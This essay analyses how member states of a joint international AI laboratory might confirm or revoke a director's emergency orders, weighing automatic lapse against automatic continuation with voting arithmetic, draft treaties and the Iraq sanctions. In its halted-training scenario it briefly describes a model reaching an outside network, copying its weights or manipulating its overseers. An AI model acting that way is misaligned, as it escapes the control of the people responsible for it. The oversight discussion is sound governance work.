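# Automatic Lapse or Automatic Continuation: How Member States Should Confirm a Joint AI Lab Director's Emergency Orders

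## Emergency orders in a joint AI laboratory

A joint AI laboratory (joint lab) is a laboratory that several states found, fund and govern under one agreement to build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. A director runs the lab, and the member states steer it through a council of voting representatives. These delegates have to travel, or at least get instructions from their capitals, before they vote, while a training run, the weeks or months of computation that produce a model, continues day and night. The founders may therefore allow the director to issue an emergency order, which is a binding instruction that takes effect at once, without the states' prior approval.

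The council reviews the order afterwards. It can vote to keep the order in force (confirmation) or to end it (revocation). The founding treaty needs a rule for cases where the council does neither. One option is automatic lapse, under which the order expires at a fixed time unless the council confirms it. The other is automatic continuation, under which the order stays in force unless the council revokes it.

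No joint lab was operating in December 2026, but one was planned. On 2 December, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission, according to the French presidency's communiqué *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). They plan to pool public computing capacity with private investment and create a research laboratory. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) reports that the laboratory will be a non-profit with 800 million euros in private pledges over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts the initial funding above one billion euros and the start of operations in the second quarter of 2027. Since private backers supply part of the money, how closely EFAI resembles a full joint lab depends on how much control the states keep.

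Other government initiatives that autumn would not create a laboratory. In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). Such a body would inspect training runs at other organisations but would have none of its own to halt. RAISE, a Commission scheme, collects pledges of models, computing time and data for scientists (The Brussels Times, *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research*, 2026).

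### Two designs and their voting rules

Proposals give the fullest picture of how states might vote in a joint lab. One is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note with a plain-English draft treaty attached. By its own description, the note is closer to work in progress than to a finished publication. AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. The proposed project is modelled on Intelsat, the organisation through which states jointly ran communications satellites from the 1960s. It would have nine founding members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban frontier training outside the project and contract development to one or more companies.

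Members would vote in proportion to their equity. The United States would hold 52 percent, the other eight founders 15 percent between them, and countries that agree not to train frontier models themselves 10 percent. Later members could buy the remaining 23 percent. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), would need two-thirds of the votes.

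The summary of the proposal also requires two-thirds of the founding members to agree to a major decision, but the draft treaty text leaves this out. The omission could matter a lot because companies may buy equity but get no votes with it. If companies bought the whole 23 percent, and only voting equity counted, the United States would hold 52 of 77 votes, just over two-thirds, and could make major decisions alone as well. Requiring the founders' consent would give the other countries a blocking minority, the smallest group of members whose opposition or abstention stops a decision. Four of the nine founders would be enough.

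Neither the summary nor the draft treaty lists halting a training run among the major decisions, so Washington could presumably confirm or end a halt by itself unless the project's scaling policy provided otherwise. That policy, which ties safety measures to a model's abilities, needs a two-thirds vote.

*Stable AGI Governance through the International AI Governance Organization (IAIGO)* (Christoph, 2024) proposes a United Nations body that would be part regulator and part joint lab, enforcing a worldwide ban on unauthorised AGI development and coordinating an international research programme. In its General Assembly, states with advanced AI would start with 100 votes each, a middle tier with 50 and the rest with 25. Top-tier states would gain votes for technological contribution and middle-tier states for population. Companies and civil society groups would share another 200. Critical decisions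 would require two-thirds of the weighted votes, and no member or coalition could exercise more than 40 percent. Taken literally, that cap would make every critical decision impossible, because any coalition with two-thirds of the votes would exceed it. Christoph presumably means the cap to apply to standing blocs. A smaller Executive Council, which would also seat company leaders, would handle operations and emergencies by qualified majority, without vetoes.

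### A halted training run

Suppose nine states run a joint lab with one vote each, and any decision needs five votes. At 2 a.m. on a Saturday, the lab's evaluators, the staff who test models for dangerous abilities, report that a model still in training has reached the outside network from a computing cluster that should have no connection to it. The director halts the training run before they know how the model connected or what it sent.

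Such a case is plausible. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September 2026 after a research model gained limited internet access. The cause in such a case might be a badly configured server, or it might be something much worse. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points out that a model can become dangerous before its training is complete, for instance by copying its own weights to outside hardware or by manipulating the people overseeing it. Nobody knows how quickly such a situation could escalate. Hastings-Woodhouse treats a jump to radically superhuman ability within hours or minutes as speculative, though nobody has thoroughly refuted it, and adds that a point of no return could come well before any takeover.

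But governments can take hours just to receive urgent news. Hastings-Woodhouse cites the American CRITIC system, a channel for urgent intelligence that dates from 1959. In its first year, it cut the time for critical reports to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one. Those times cover only delivery to one government. In the halted run, nine governments must each receive a technical report, find someone who can judge it, agree on a position at home and instruct a delegate, starting on a Saturday morning.

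Halting first also does little harm, at least for a while. Developers routinely save copies of a model during training, so a halted run can usually resume from a recent copy with little loss beyond the time the chips sit idle. That loss grows with the length of the halt. Someone could also use a safety concern as cover for sabotage, as Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges in discussing who should be able to stop a run, and a director could be mistaken or overcautious. These are the reasons for the states to review the order.

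### The parts of an emergency clause

An emergency clause, the treaty provision that grants and limits the director's power, has seven parts. The table lists them in the order they apply. The seven-day period is only an example.

| Part | What it settles | In the halted run |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Which facts allow the director to act alone | A model in training has reached the outside network |
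| Immediate effect | What the order can command, and from what moment | Training stops at once and staff cut the connection |
| Notice to states | Who must hear, how soon and with what evidence | All nine governments receive the evaluators' report |
| Confirmation period | The time between the order and the moment it expires if unconfirmed | Seven days, ending at two o'clock the next Saturday morning |
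| Result of silence | What becomes of the order if the council decides nothing | The lab may resume training, or the halt stands |
| Votes required | How many votes confirm or revoke | Five of nine |
| Consequences of refusal | What follows for the order and the director if the council rejects it | The halt ends, and the treaty may bar the director from repeating it |

Some of these parts, such as the trigger, are hard to write. A trigger can name an observable event, such as a connection to the outside network, or require a judgment. Christoph's emergency powers apply when AGI systems "display dangerous behaviors", and a state that dislikes a halt could dispute that in almost any case. Hastings-Woodhouse prefers thresholds that the project sets in advance and tests to show when a model has crossed them, but concedes that the science of such tests is immature.

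An emergency order can take effect immediately only if someone is able to carry it out. Hastings-Woodhouse would keep the data centres physically separate from outside networks, which rules out a remote off switch. One designated person on site would execute every pause, and would have no dealings with the model while on duty so that it could not talk them out of it. A joint lab might need several such people. Forethought's project would put half its computing power in the United States and half in other founding countries, and halting only some of the sites might be of little use.

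### Lapse and continuation applied to the halt

Under automatic lapse, the seven-day period starts when the director signs the order. If five states vote to confirm within that period, the halt remains in force. Otherwise the order expires the following Saturday, whatever the reason for the missing votes, and the lab may resume training.

Work does not resume on its own when a halt expires. Someone still has to tell the engineers to go ahead, and a director who believes the model is dangerous may delay doing so. A careful treaty would therefore specify whether the lab must resume work once a halt expires or is merely permitted to. The director might also try a reissue, a new order that repeats the substance of one that has expired or that the council has refused.

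Under automatic continuation, the order has no such expiry date. The halt stands until five states vote to revoke it or the director withdraws it. The treaty may still set a deadline for the council to meet, but the order remains in place if the council misses it. The states that want training to resume must therefore collect the five votes.

Suppose the council meets on the Wednesday, studies the report, concludes that the connection was a harmless server fault, and votes six to three to reject the halt. This is a refusal, meaning a council vote that rejects the order on its merits. The halt ends under both automatic lapse and automatic continuation, where the six votes amount to a revocation in the latter case.

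The council fails to decide when it neither confirms nor revokes an order, because it does not meet, lacks a quorum (the minimum attendance for a valid vote) or falls short of the required votes. For example, four states might vote to confirm the halt and three against it, while two abstain because their own experts have not finished reading. Neither side then has the five votes it needs. With automatic lapse, the lab may resume training on Saturday although only three states wanted that, while with automatic continuation the run stays halted on the support of four. The treaty has to determine the outcome even though the council has reached no view on whether the model is dangerous. Supporters of the two rules disagree mostly about this situation, because an order that five states vote to confirm or revoke has the same outcome under either rule.

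### Pauses and reviews in existing proposals

Forethought argues that being able to pause, even for a few months at a time, could be hugely valuable during a period of very fast AI progress. Its proposal would also give the leaders of all founding members access to kill switches in the data centres, to stop the United States from seizing the project. The proposal does not provide for emergency orders by a director, a vote to confirm them, or a procedure for turning the machines back on.

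Treaties that restrict AI development rather than pool it approach emergencies differently. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes that each state prepare and regularly test a plan for stopping a training run before or immediately after it crosses a limit on computation. Each government would act within its own jurisdiction, so the question of whether other states should confirm its decisions hardly arises. The draft treaties of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, come closer to raising that question.

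Christoph sets out the most explicit emergency procedure for an international body. The Executive Council's chair and at least two deputy chairs can together order the immediate shutdown of a high-risk system, and the full Council must review the action within 48 hours. Alternatively, two-thirds of the available Council members can enact an emergency measure, which the full Council reviews within seven days. Both procedures differ from a director's order because at least three officials must agree before anything happens, which in the halted run would require three of them to be awake.

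The required outcome of the review is less clear. Christoph does not specify what happens if the Council meets at hour 47 and splits. The text on the second route refers to "potential modification" of the measure, which suggests that the measure stands until the Council changes it, as under automatic continuation. But this inference rests on two words, and a state that wanted the system back on could argue that a shutdown without a completed review has lost its authority.

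Hastings-Woodhouse gives the fullest account of how to stop a training run, but it covers a project belonging to the United States government alone and overseen by a board of technical experts instead of state delegates. Any member of the technical staff could stop training at once. A written justification would go to the internal compliance and risk teams within an hour, and a credible threat would be reported to the board and a senior official within several more hours. Longer pauses would need more senior approval, and the board would make the final decision on whether to extend the pause or resume training.

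That sounds like automatic lapse, since a pause without senior approval would presumably expire. But Hastings-Woodhouse also requires that, before training resumes, the technical teams give the board a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptable. Under that requirement, the run stays halted until someone presents the safety case, much as it would under automatic continuation. If the board split evenly, members could cite the missing approval as grounds for restarting the model or the missing safety case as grounds for keeping it off.

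## When the two rules give different results

When the nine states split four to three over the halted training run, with two abstaining, the halt ended under automatic lapse but continued under automatic continuation. If both abstainers had voted, one side would have reached the five votes it needed, and the two rules would have given the same result. In a council of any size, the rules give the same result when every state votes, provided the treaty sets the thresholds for confirming and ending an order to match.

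### Matching the thresholds

In a council of N members with one vote each, S members vote for the order, O vote against it, and the rest abstain or are absent. Under automatic lapse, the order stays in force if S ≥ q, where q is the number of votes needed to confirm it. Under automatic continuation, it stays in force if O < r, where r is the number needed to revoke it.

If everyone votes, then O = N − S. The order survives under continuation if N − S < r, which is the same as S ≥ N − r + 1. The two rules therefore keep exactly the same orders when

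q = N − r + 1.

In a council of ten, requiring seven votes to confirm an order is equivalent to requiring four to revoke it. An order with seven supporters has at most three opponents, too few to revoke it. An order with six supporters is one vote short of confirmation, and its four opponents are enough to revoke it.

Four votes are also enough to block a confirmation that needs seven. *The topology of simple games* (2025) treats voting rules as games in which some groups of members win and the others lose. Every such game has a dual, in which a group wins exactly when the members outside it would lose the original game. The groups that win the dual are therefore those that can block a decision in the original, so revocation by a blocking minority is the dual of confirmation. This also holds for weighted votes, because the definition refers to groups rather than head counts.

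Negotiators may still react very differently to the two versions, because requiring seven votes to confirm an order sounds like ordinary caution, while letting four votes revoke it sounds like minority rule. *Submajority Rules* (Vermeule, 2005) uses its title phrase for rules that let a voting minority change the status quo, such as the provision that lets a fifth of the legislators present in either house of the US Congress force a roll-call vote. If all ten states vote, though, a minority of four can end the order under either rule.

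Even when every delegate votes, requiring the same number of votes to confirm an order as to revoke it does not guarantee that the two rules give the same result. They do with nine states and a threshold of five, because fewer than five votes to confirm means at least five to revoke. With ten states and a threshold of six, a five–five tie neither confirms nor revokes the order, so it ends under automatic lapse but stays in force under automatic continuation. Raising the threshold to seven makes the rules disagree on six–four and four–six splits as well.

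The table shows a council of ten in which confirming an order takes six votes and revoking it takes either six or five. The two rules give the same result only when revoking takes five votes.

| For / against / not voting | Lapse, six to confirm | Continuation, six to revoke | Continuation, five to revoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 / 4 / 0 | Stands | Stands | Stands |
| 5 / 5 / 0 | Expires | Stands | Ends |
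| 4 / 6 / 0 | Expires | Ends | Ends |
| 5 / 3 / 2 | Expires | Stands | Stands |
| 2 / 4 / 4 | Expires | Stands | Stands |
| 0 / 0 / 10 (no meeting) | Expires | Stands | Stands |

In the fourth row, five states support the order, three oppose it and two delegates miss the meeting. Five votes are too few to confirm the order and three are too few to revoke it, so it expires under lapse and stands under continuation. If both missing delegates had attended and at least one had supported the order, it would have stood under both rules. If both had opposed it, the vote would have tied at five to five. The order would then have expired under lapse, while under continuation it would have stood if revocation required six votes and been revoked if it required five.

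With matched thresholds, the default changes the result only when members abstain, stay away or never meet. Continuation keeps every order that lapse keeps, plus those on which the council fails to decide. Lapse could keep an order that continuation ends only if q members supported it and r opposed it, which is impossible because it would take N + 1 votes from N members.

### Absent and abstaining members

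The effect of a member state's absence depends on how the treaty counts votes. If a motion needs a fixed number of votes to pass, an absence has the same effect as a vote against it. An absence therefore works against the order when the motion is to confirm it, and in the order's favor when the motion is to revoke it.

Vermeule (2005), in *Absolute Voting Rules*, contrasts such thresholds with simple voting rules, which count only members who are present and voting. In Vermeule's example, 40 members of a 100-member body vote for a measure, 20 vote against it and 40 do not vote. The measure passes under a simple majority but fails under an absolute majority, which requires 51 votes. If the ten states used a simple majority, they would confirm the order by five votes to three, and a motion to revoke it would fail by three to five, so the order would stand under either default. When only the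 votes cast are counted, the two defaults therefore give different results only if the vote is tied or no valid meeting takes place.

Requiring only a majority of the members present also lets a small group decide. Vermeule describes a vote in which 51 of 100 members attend and 26 of them pass a measure that would have lost 74 to 26 with everyone present. In a council of ten with a quorum of six, four states could confirm an order by four votes to two while four more opponents were absent.

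The quorum gives delegates on the losing side a reason to leave. Laruelle and Valenciano (2010), in *Majorities with a quorum*, compare four things a voter can do: vote yes, vote no, abstain in the room or stay at home. When there is a quorum, staying at home can defeat a proposal that a "no" vote would not. Suppose the quorum is six and eight of the ten delegates attend, five for the order and three against. The three opponents would lose the vote, but if they walk out, only five delegates remain and the council cannot confirm the order, so it expires under automatic lapse. Under automatic continuation, the order's supporters can do the same. If three of them face five opponents who want to revoke the order, they can keep it in force by leaving.

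Fixed thresholds make walkouts pointless, but they also prevent states from staying neutral. Laruelle and Valenciano point out that abstaining, staying at home and voting no all have the same effect under an absolute majority, so an indifferent voter has to favour one side. A state that abstained because its experts needed another week would in effect be voting to let training resume under the lapse rule, or to keep the machines off under the continuation rule.

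They also analyse a rule that avoids both problems, which they believe nobody has ever used. Under this rule, a proposal passes if the "yes" votes exceed half of all members, not counting those who attend and abstain. If the two undecided states send delegates to abstain, five votes out of eight confirm the order. If they stay at home, the order fails because five out of ten is not more than half. Abstaining in person is therefore neutral, and a walkout achieves no more than a "no" vote. For a joint lab, the rule would at least require undecided governments to send a delegate if they want to stay neutral.

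Some abstentions are not honest. Vermeule notes that under an absolute rule, a member can help defeat a measure without openly opposing it, by claiming to have other business or to want to suspend judgment. A government that wanted training to resume could do this under lapse, and one that wanted the halt to last could do it under continuation. Vermeule defends such evasion in some circumstances, for instance when an open vote would mainly expose members to pressure from narrow interest groups. But in a joint lab, it would make it harder for the other states to tell whether a government had not understood the evaluators' report or had understood it and disagreed.

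### A council of two

In a council of two that acts by consensus, the rules can give different results even when both members vote. Confirming or revoking an order takes both votes, so either member alone can end the order under automatic lapse by refusing to confirm it, or keep it in force under automatic continuation by refusing to revoke it. To match a two-vote confirmation, the treaty would have to let either member revoke an order alone, so that one member's opposition would end it under either rule.

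Such a council appears in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its Director-General would head a technical body that supervises other organisations' training runs, so the role only partly resembles that of a joint lab's director. The Executive Council would at first consist of the United States and China. When inaction poses a security risk, the Director-General could immediately change the limits on training computation, the size of chip cluster that requires monitoring or the boundaries of restricted research. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it, and either member could veto approval. If the Director-General lowered the ceiling on training runs from the draft's 10²⁴ operations, the old ceiling would therefore return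 unless both Washington and Beijing approved the change.

Orders to pause a training run would work differently. The technical body could pause a run that showed worrying capabilities or behaviour until it judged the run safe to continue, and the draft sets no expiry date. But each member of the Executive Council can veto the technical body's decisions, so presumably a single veto would end a pause. The draft therefore makes changed limits lapse unless both governments confirm them, but lets pauses continue unless one government revokes them. By the formula above, the two rules give the same result when both governments vote, because an order survives only if both accept it. If one government accepts the order and the other stays silent, a new limit expires but a pause stands.

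### The cost of each error

If the council fails to decide, automatic lapse can end a justified order, and automatic continuation can keep an unjustified one in force. A rough calculation can compare these two mistakes.

Let p be the chance that an order is justified. Let a be the chance that the states fail to confirm a justified order, and b the chance that they fail to revoke an unjustified one. Ending a justified order causes a loss of L1, and keeping an unjustified one causes a loss of L2. The expected loss, meaning the chance of a mistake multiplied by its cost, is p·a·L1 under lapse and (1 − p)·b·L2 under continuation. Lapse is the better rule if

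p·a·L1 < (1 − p)·b·L2.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that 60 percent of orders are justified, and that the states fail to confirm 20 percent of those and fail to revoke 30 percent of the unjustified ones. If an order halts a training run, restarting a dangerous model might cause a loss of 100 units, and leaving a harmless one idle might cause a loss of 10. The expected loss per order is then 0.6 × 0.2 × 100 = 12 under lapse and 0.4 × 0.3 × 10 = 1.2 under continuation, a tenth as much.

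An order might cut member states off from a model their public services already rely on. Wrongly restoring access might cause a loss of 10, and wrongly withholding it a loss of 50. The expected loss would then be 1.2 under lapse and 6 under continuation, so lapse would be the better rule for this order.

The probabilities balance in both cases (0.6 × 0.2 and 0.4 × 0.3 both equal 0.12), so only the sizes of the losses determine which rule is better. The estimate of p would have to be badly wrong to reverse either result. Lapse becomes better for the halted run only if fewer than about 13 percent of orders are justified, and continuation becomes better for the access order only if more than about 88 percent are.

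The inequality leaves out two other mistakes, confirming an unjustified order and revoking a justified one, but they don't affect the comparison. When the council has enough votes to confirm or revoke an order, the outcome is the same under both rules, so wrong decisions add the same loss to each side. Strictly, a and b should therefore count only failures to decide. If the council is equally likely to fail on justified and unjustified orders, those rates cancel, and lapse is better whenever p·L1 < (1 − p)·L2. The founders would then need to estimate only how often the director will be right and how much loss each error would cause, though these estimates are still hard to make.

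The losses also build up at different speeds. An idle cluster costs more every week, whereas a dangerous model might do its damage in the first hours after a restart. Under continuation, a council that fails to revoke a mistaken halt on Wednesday can try again the following week. The rule may also affect attendance, because supporters of an order have more reason to attend when it will lapse unless confirmed, and opponents have more reason to attend when it will continue unless revoked.

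The most serious omission is the rule's effect on which orders a director issues. A director who expects the states to let an order expire may not issue it, even if it is needed, while a director whose orders stand by default can act on weaker evidence. So both p and the number of orders will probably differ between the two rules.

The earlier figures give some idea of how much this could matter. For ten halts, six justified and four not, the expected loss is 120 under lapse and 12 under continuation. Each additional unjustified halt adds 3 under continuation, so the director would have to issue 36 of them to cancel continuation's advantage. For ten access orders, the expected loss is 12 under lapse and 60 under continuation. A justified order that the director never issues causes a loss of the full 10 instead of an expected 2, so the director would have to withhold all six justified orders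 for lapse to do as badly as continuation. These calculations make continuation look slightly better than it is, because an unjustified order also does some harm in the days before the council meets.

### How the fallback shapes bargaining

A director can also choose the contents of an order with the vote in mind. The classic analysis of this problem is Romer and Rosenthal's *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978). It models local referendums in which an official, such as a school superintendent, proposes a budget that voters can only accept or reject. If they reject it, spending goes to a fallback level that the law fixes in advance. The official wants the largest budget that will pass.

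Voters accept any budget they like at least as much as the fallback. Suppose the deciding voter would ideally spend 100 and dislikes overspending and underspending equally. If the fallback is 80, this voter will accept up to 120. If it is zero, the voter will accept up to 200, because double the ideal budget is no worse than having no schools. The further the fallback is below 100, the larger the budget the official can get by threatening voters with it. If the fallback is already above 100, the official cannot get an increase.

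Romer and Rosenthal also describe a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. Voters will approve a more expensive replacement if the old bridge is in worse condition, even though the best size for the new bridge does not depend on the old one's condition. In Oregon, the amount that school districts could levy without a vote depended on their spending in 1916. Romer and Rosenthal predicted that districts with a low base would end up spending more, but they did not test this prediction in the 1978 article.

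Romer and Rosenthal drew a warning from this about sunset laws, which end public programmes unless the legislature renews them. Legislators adopt these laws to control agencies, but if ending a programme would be disastrous, the agency can demand more when it comes up for renewal. They thought this especially likely when legislators were swamped with reviews or distracted by a crisis.

A joint lab's director could be in the same position. Suppose the deciding state wants a 20-day halt, the director orders 40 days, and the council can confirm the order but not amend it. If a possibly dangerous model would otherwise restart on Saturday, that state will accept the 40 days, by the same arithmetic as in the budget example. If the treaty instead kept a basic 15-day halt in place whenever the longer order failed, the state would accept no more than 25 days.

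Automatic continuation alone does not remove the threat. If revocation ends the halt altogether, the states still have to choose between 40 days and none. With matched thresholds and full attendance, the director gets the same 40 days as under automatic lapse. The director's leverage comes from sole control of the text. Romer and Rosenthal contrast this with open competition among proposals, which would ordinarily produce the median voter's preferred outcome. Letting the council amend an emergency order would therefore weaken the director under either rule.

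The default matters more once states can bargain over a replacement. Suppose that in the council of ten, where confirming or revoking the order takes six votes, five states want the 40-day halt, three want none and two want 20 days. Under lapse, the five need one more vote and will have to offer a shorter halt to get it. Under continuation, the three opponents and two moderates have only five votes between them, so the 40-day halt stands without any concession. If five votes were enough to revoke, the moderates could also press the supporters for a shorter halt. But they would have to threaten to vote for an immediate restart, which they do not want, whereas under lapse they need only threaten to withhold their votes.

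Romer and Rosenthal assumed a single vote with full turnout, an official who knows exactly what every voter wants, and no coalitions or vote trading. They also assumed that the official always wants more, which is a stronger assumption than a lab director's case needs, but they show that the analysis barely changes if the official only wants more than any of the voters. The single vote is a bigger problem, because a director will face the same states again, and they may remember an order that asked for twice what was necessary.

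Repeated votes also change how the states behave. *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo* (Dziuda and Loeper, 2010) models two players whose preferences shift with conditions. A policy stays in place until both agree to change it. For example, a fiscal conservative may see the need for more spending in a recession but vote against it, fearing that others will block cuts once the economy recovers. In the model, sufficiently patient players can stop responding to events altogether, even if their preferences are very similar. This bias toward the existing policy persists in larger groups and grows with the number of votes needed for a change.

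For the same reason, a state that considered a model dangerous might refuse to confirm a halt if it expected other states to block a restart later. Dziuda and Loeper find that an automatic sunset, which restores the same fallback each time, removes this motive and improves overall welfare under fairly mild conditions. This finding would support lapse only if each confirmation also expired. If a confirmed order stayed in force until the council revoked it, the states would face the same problem from the first confirmation onwards.

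Other budget models give more support to continuation. *Mandatory versus Discretionary Spending* (Bowen, Chen and Eraslan, 2014) finds that programmes that continue by default can leave both parties better off than programmes that need regular renewal, if the parties are patient, power changes hands often and their views are not too far apart. *Efficiency of Flexible Budgetary Institutions* (Bowen, Chen and colleagues, 2016) finds that neither rule works well alone when the value of a programme changes over time. Spending on expiring programmes shifts with whichever party makes the next proposal, while spending on continuing ones can get stuck at an outdated level. The parties can avoid both problems by combining the two kinds of programme, choosing suitable expiry dates or tying spending to conditions, as Canada does when it links the duration of unemployment benefits to local unemployment.

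These models of repeated bargaining concern budgets or an abstract choice between two policies, mostly with only two parties. A nine-month halt with repeated votes would resemble these situations fairly closely. In the first week after a 2 a.m. alarm, though, the states will probably think more about whether the evaluators are right than about their future bargaining positions.

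## The case for orders that expire unless states confirm them

The main argument for automatic lapse concerns consent. Founders let a director act without a vote because the council cannot meet at 2 a.m. on a Saturday, but it can meet by Wednesday. On this view, the director only borrows the council's authority until soon after the states are able to meet. If the halt is still in force on the eighth day without a vote, the director is deciding a question that the states kept for themselves.

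Boon (2014) similarly argues in *Terminating Security Council Sanctions* that UN sanctions, such as trade bans, arms embargoes and asset freezes, are temporary by nature. The Security Council imposes them in response to threats to peace. They have to be necessary and proportionate to a threat, so they should end when it does. The same reasoning applies to a halted training run. The evaluators' report justifies the halt while nobody knows how the model reached the outside network. Once the engineers know, the report no longer justifies the halt, and anyone who wants to extend it needs a new justification.

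Consent alone is not a sufficient reason to prefer automatic lapse. States that sign a treaty with automatic continuation have consented to that rule too, and in a council that votes by majority, a confirmed order binds the states that voted against it. The case for lapse therefore also needs evidence that emergency measures tend to outlast the need for them, or that governments will grant a director more power if the orders expire automatically. Most of the evidence on both points comes from the Security Council, but two draft treaties on AI already contain a lapse clause.

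### The thirty-day clause in MIRI's drafts

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has published two versions of a treaty that would ban the development of superintelligence. The first, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared in September 2025 on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a book about the dangers of such systems. Like the later draft with a council of two, it lets the Director-General change the limits on training, chip clusters and research immediately, but after thirty days the change needs the approval of an Executive Council.

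That council would have 15 members: the five permanent members of the Security Council (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten others that the treaty's parties elect for two-year terms. Under the voting procedure in the If Anyone Builds It draft, the council first seeks consensus. If it finds none within 24 hours, it votes, and the change stays in force only if a majority of the members present and voting support it. No member has a veto, so if 13 members attended and split seven to five with one abstention, a lower ceiling on training runs would stand even if the United States and China both voted against it.

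The November 2025 version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, keeps the thirty days but reduces the council to the United States and China. The September council would seek consensus for up to 24 hours and then take a majority vote. The November version drops both the time limit and the vote, so the council can confirm an order only by consensus.

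Each government's veto over the technical body also applies during the thirty days. The drafters' notes confirm that the body's quick decisions are subject to the veto and make no exception for emergency changes, so either government could presumably strike down a new ceiling on the second day. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement describes the changes as lasting "up to thirty days", which fits that reading. The September text has no express way to cut the period short. The thirty days have thus changed from a guaranteed period to a maximum. An official's temporary change now lasts the full month only if neither government vetoes it, and continues after that only if both actively approve it.

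The November clause protects consent better, because neither superpower can be bound for more than a month by a limit it never accepted. The drafters chose the smaller council because they expect powerful states to join only if the agreement serves their interests, and because they think the agreement will be more flexible if fewer parties have to agree to modify it. But the draft allows the council to expand, which would reduce that flexibility because every new member would bring another veto.

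Neither draft provides for a joint lab, where letting an order lapse could be more dangerous. If a lowered ceiling on training runs expired under the November draft, the previous ceiling would return, and the drafters expect models trained below that ceiling to be safe with current algorithms. If a joint lab's halt expired, the lab could resume training a frontier model that its own evaluators had flagged. The November draft's pauses on single training runs, which resemble such a halt more closely, have no expiry date.

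The thirty-day period is not based on any study of how fast councils act. The September drafters describe themselves as "not well-versed in international law" and their text as illustrative. The November drafters call their numbers best guesses.

### The reverse veto and the Iraq sanctions

The Security Council has a longer record with both rules. It has 15 members, and a substantive decision needs nine votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members. Galbraith (2015), in *Ending Security Council Resolutions*, explains that a resolution without an end date generally stays in force until the Council passes another one to undo it, which any permanent member can veto. The legal scholar David Caron called this power to block termination the "reverse veto" in 1993.

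The best-known example is the embargo on Iraq. The Council imposed it in August 1990, four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait, to make the Iraqi army withdraw. A US-led coalition drove the army out early in 1991, but the Council then tied the embargo to new demands, above all that Iraq give up its weapons of mass destruction. The embargo lasted until May 2003, after another US-led coalition had overthrown the Iraqi government.

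Resolution 687, which did this, set terms for ending the embargo. MERIP's *Security Council Conflicts over Sanctions* (1995), an article by Sarah Graham-Brown, describes the dispute over two of its paragraphs. Under paragraph 22, the ban on buying Iraqi oil "shall have no further force or effect" once Iraq had met the disarmament terms and a compensation fund existed. Under paragraph 21, lifting the ban on sales to Iraq depended on sixty-day reviews of the government's "policies and practices", including whether it had carried out all relevant resolutions. France, Russia and China thought Iraq was close to satisfying paragraph 22. The United States and Britain refused to lift the sanctions in stages and insisted that Iraq first comply fully with every relevant resolution.

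Because the terms were vague, each permanent member could decide for itself whether Iraq had met them, and any one that was unconvinced could keep the embargo in place. According to Graham-Brown, the United States made clear that it wanted to keep the sanctions even if that obviously meant "moving the goalposts". The states on the other side had their own interests too, since France and Russia were discussing new oil fields with Baghdad and Iraq owed Russia large debts.

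Technical evidence did not resolve the disagreement. Rolf Ekeus, who led the UN weapons inspectors, reported that a monitoring system was in place and being tested, but he doubted that Iraq had told the truth about its past programmes, and both camps cited him. Opposing camps on a joint lab's council could easily do the same with a report from evaluators who had found the faulty server but could not rule out that the model had sent something through it.

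The Iraq case is also relevant to two safeguards that a treaty might use instead of an expiry date. One is a compulsory review. The Council held reviews, but the embargo stayed in force when a review ended without agreement. The other is a stated condition for ending the measure, such as a halt that lasts "until the model is safe". Unless the treaty names someone who can declare the condition met, the states will fight over whether it has been met.

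If nobody can end a measure, states may also find new uses for it. Galbraith points out that the reverse veto protected the resolutions on the 1991 war from repeal, and that the United States later cited them as legal grounds for invading Iraq in 2003. In a joint lab, a member state could use a halt that began with a network fault as leverage in a dispute over who may use the finished model.

Still, automatic continuation does not require the revocation rule that caused the problem with Iraq, which let any one of five governments keep the embargo in place. A revocation rule could instead match the power to block a resolution, so that any one permanent member, or any seven of the 15 members together, could end one already in force. France could then have ended the embargo alone. In a nine-state lab where any five votes decide, no single government holds a reverse veto, so the Iraq case is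 a warning mainly for councils that work by consensus or give some members vetoes. In Forethought's proposed project, Washington could keep a halt in place against everyone else whether orders lapse or continue by default, because its votes alone would be enough to confirm it.

### Time limits after Iraq

An expiry date shifts the power of the veto from a measure's supporters to its opponents. When a resolution expires unless the Council renews it, a single permanent member can end the measure by vetoing renewal, as Russia did with the UN sanctions on Mali in 2023. After the experience with Iraq, many governments preferred resolutions that expire. Boon cites the sanctions scholars David Cortright and George Lopez, who called the demand for sunset clauses a direct outgrowth of the Iraq embargo. *A Decade of Sanctions against Iraq* (Oette 2002) already described the end of unlimited sanctions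 in the Council's practice.

The Council never agreed on time limits as a policy. Boon recounts that a working group gave up on the question in 2003 after more than two years. The United States and Britain feared that a government under time-limited sanctions would do much less to satisfy the Council. Opponents of time limits also expected veto threats at every renewal. China, France and Russia replied that the Council could always extend the measures if the target did not comply. Renewable twelve-month terms still became the most common arrangement. Opinio Juris' *For More Effective Sanctions, Time to Examine Question of Termination* (2014), Boon's short version of the argument, notes that sanctions against terrorism and the spread of weapons more often have no end date, while those meant to manage a conflict usually run for 12 to 18 months at a time.

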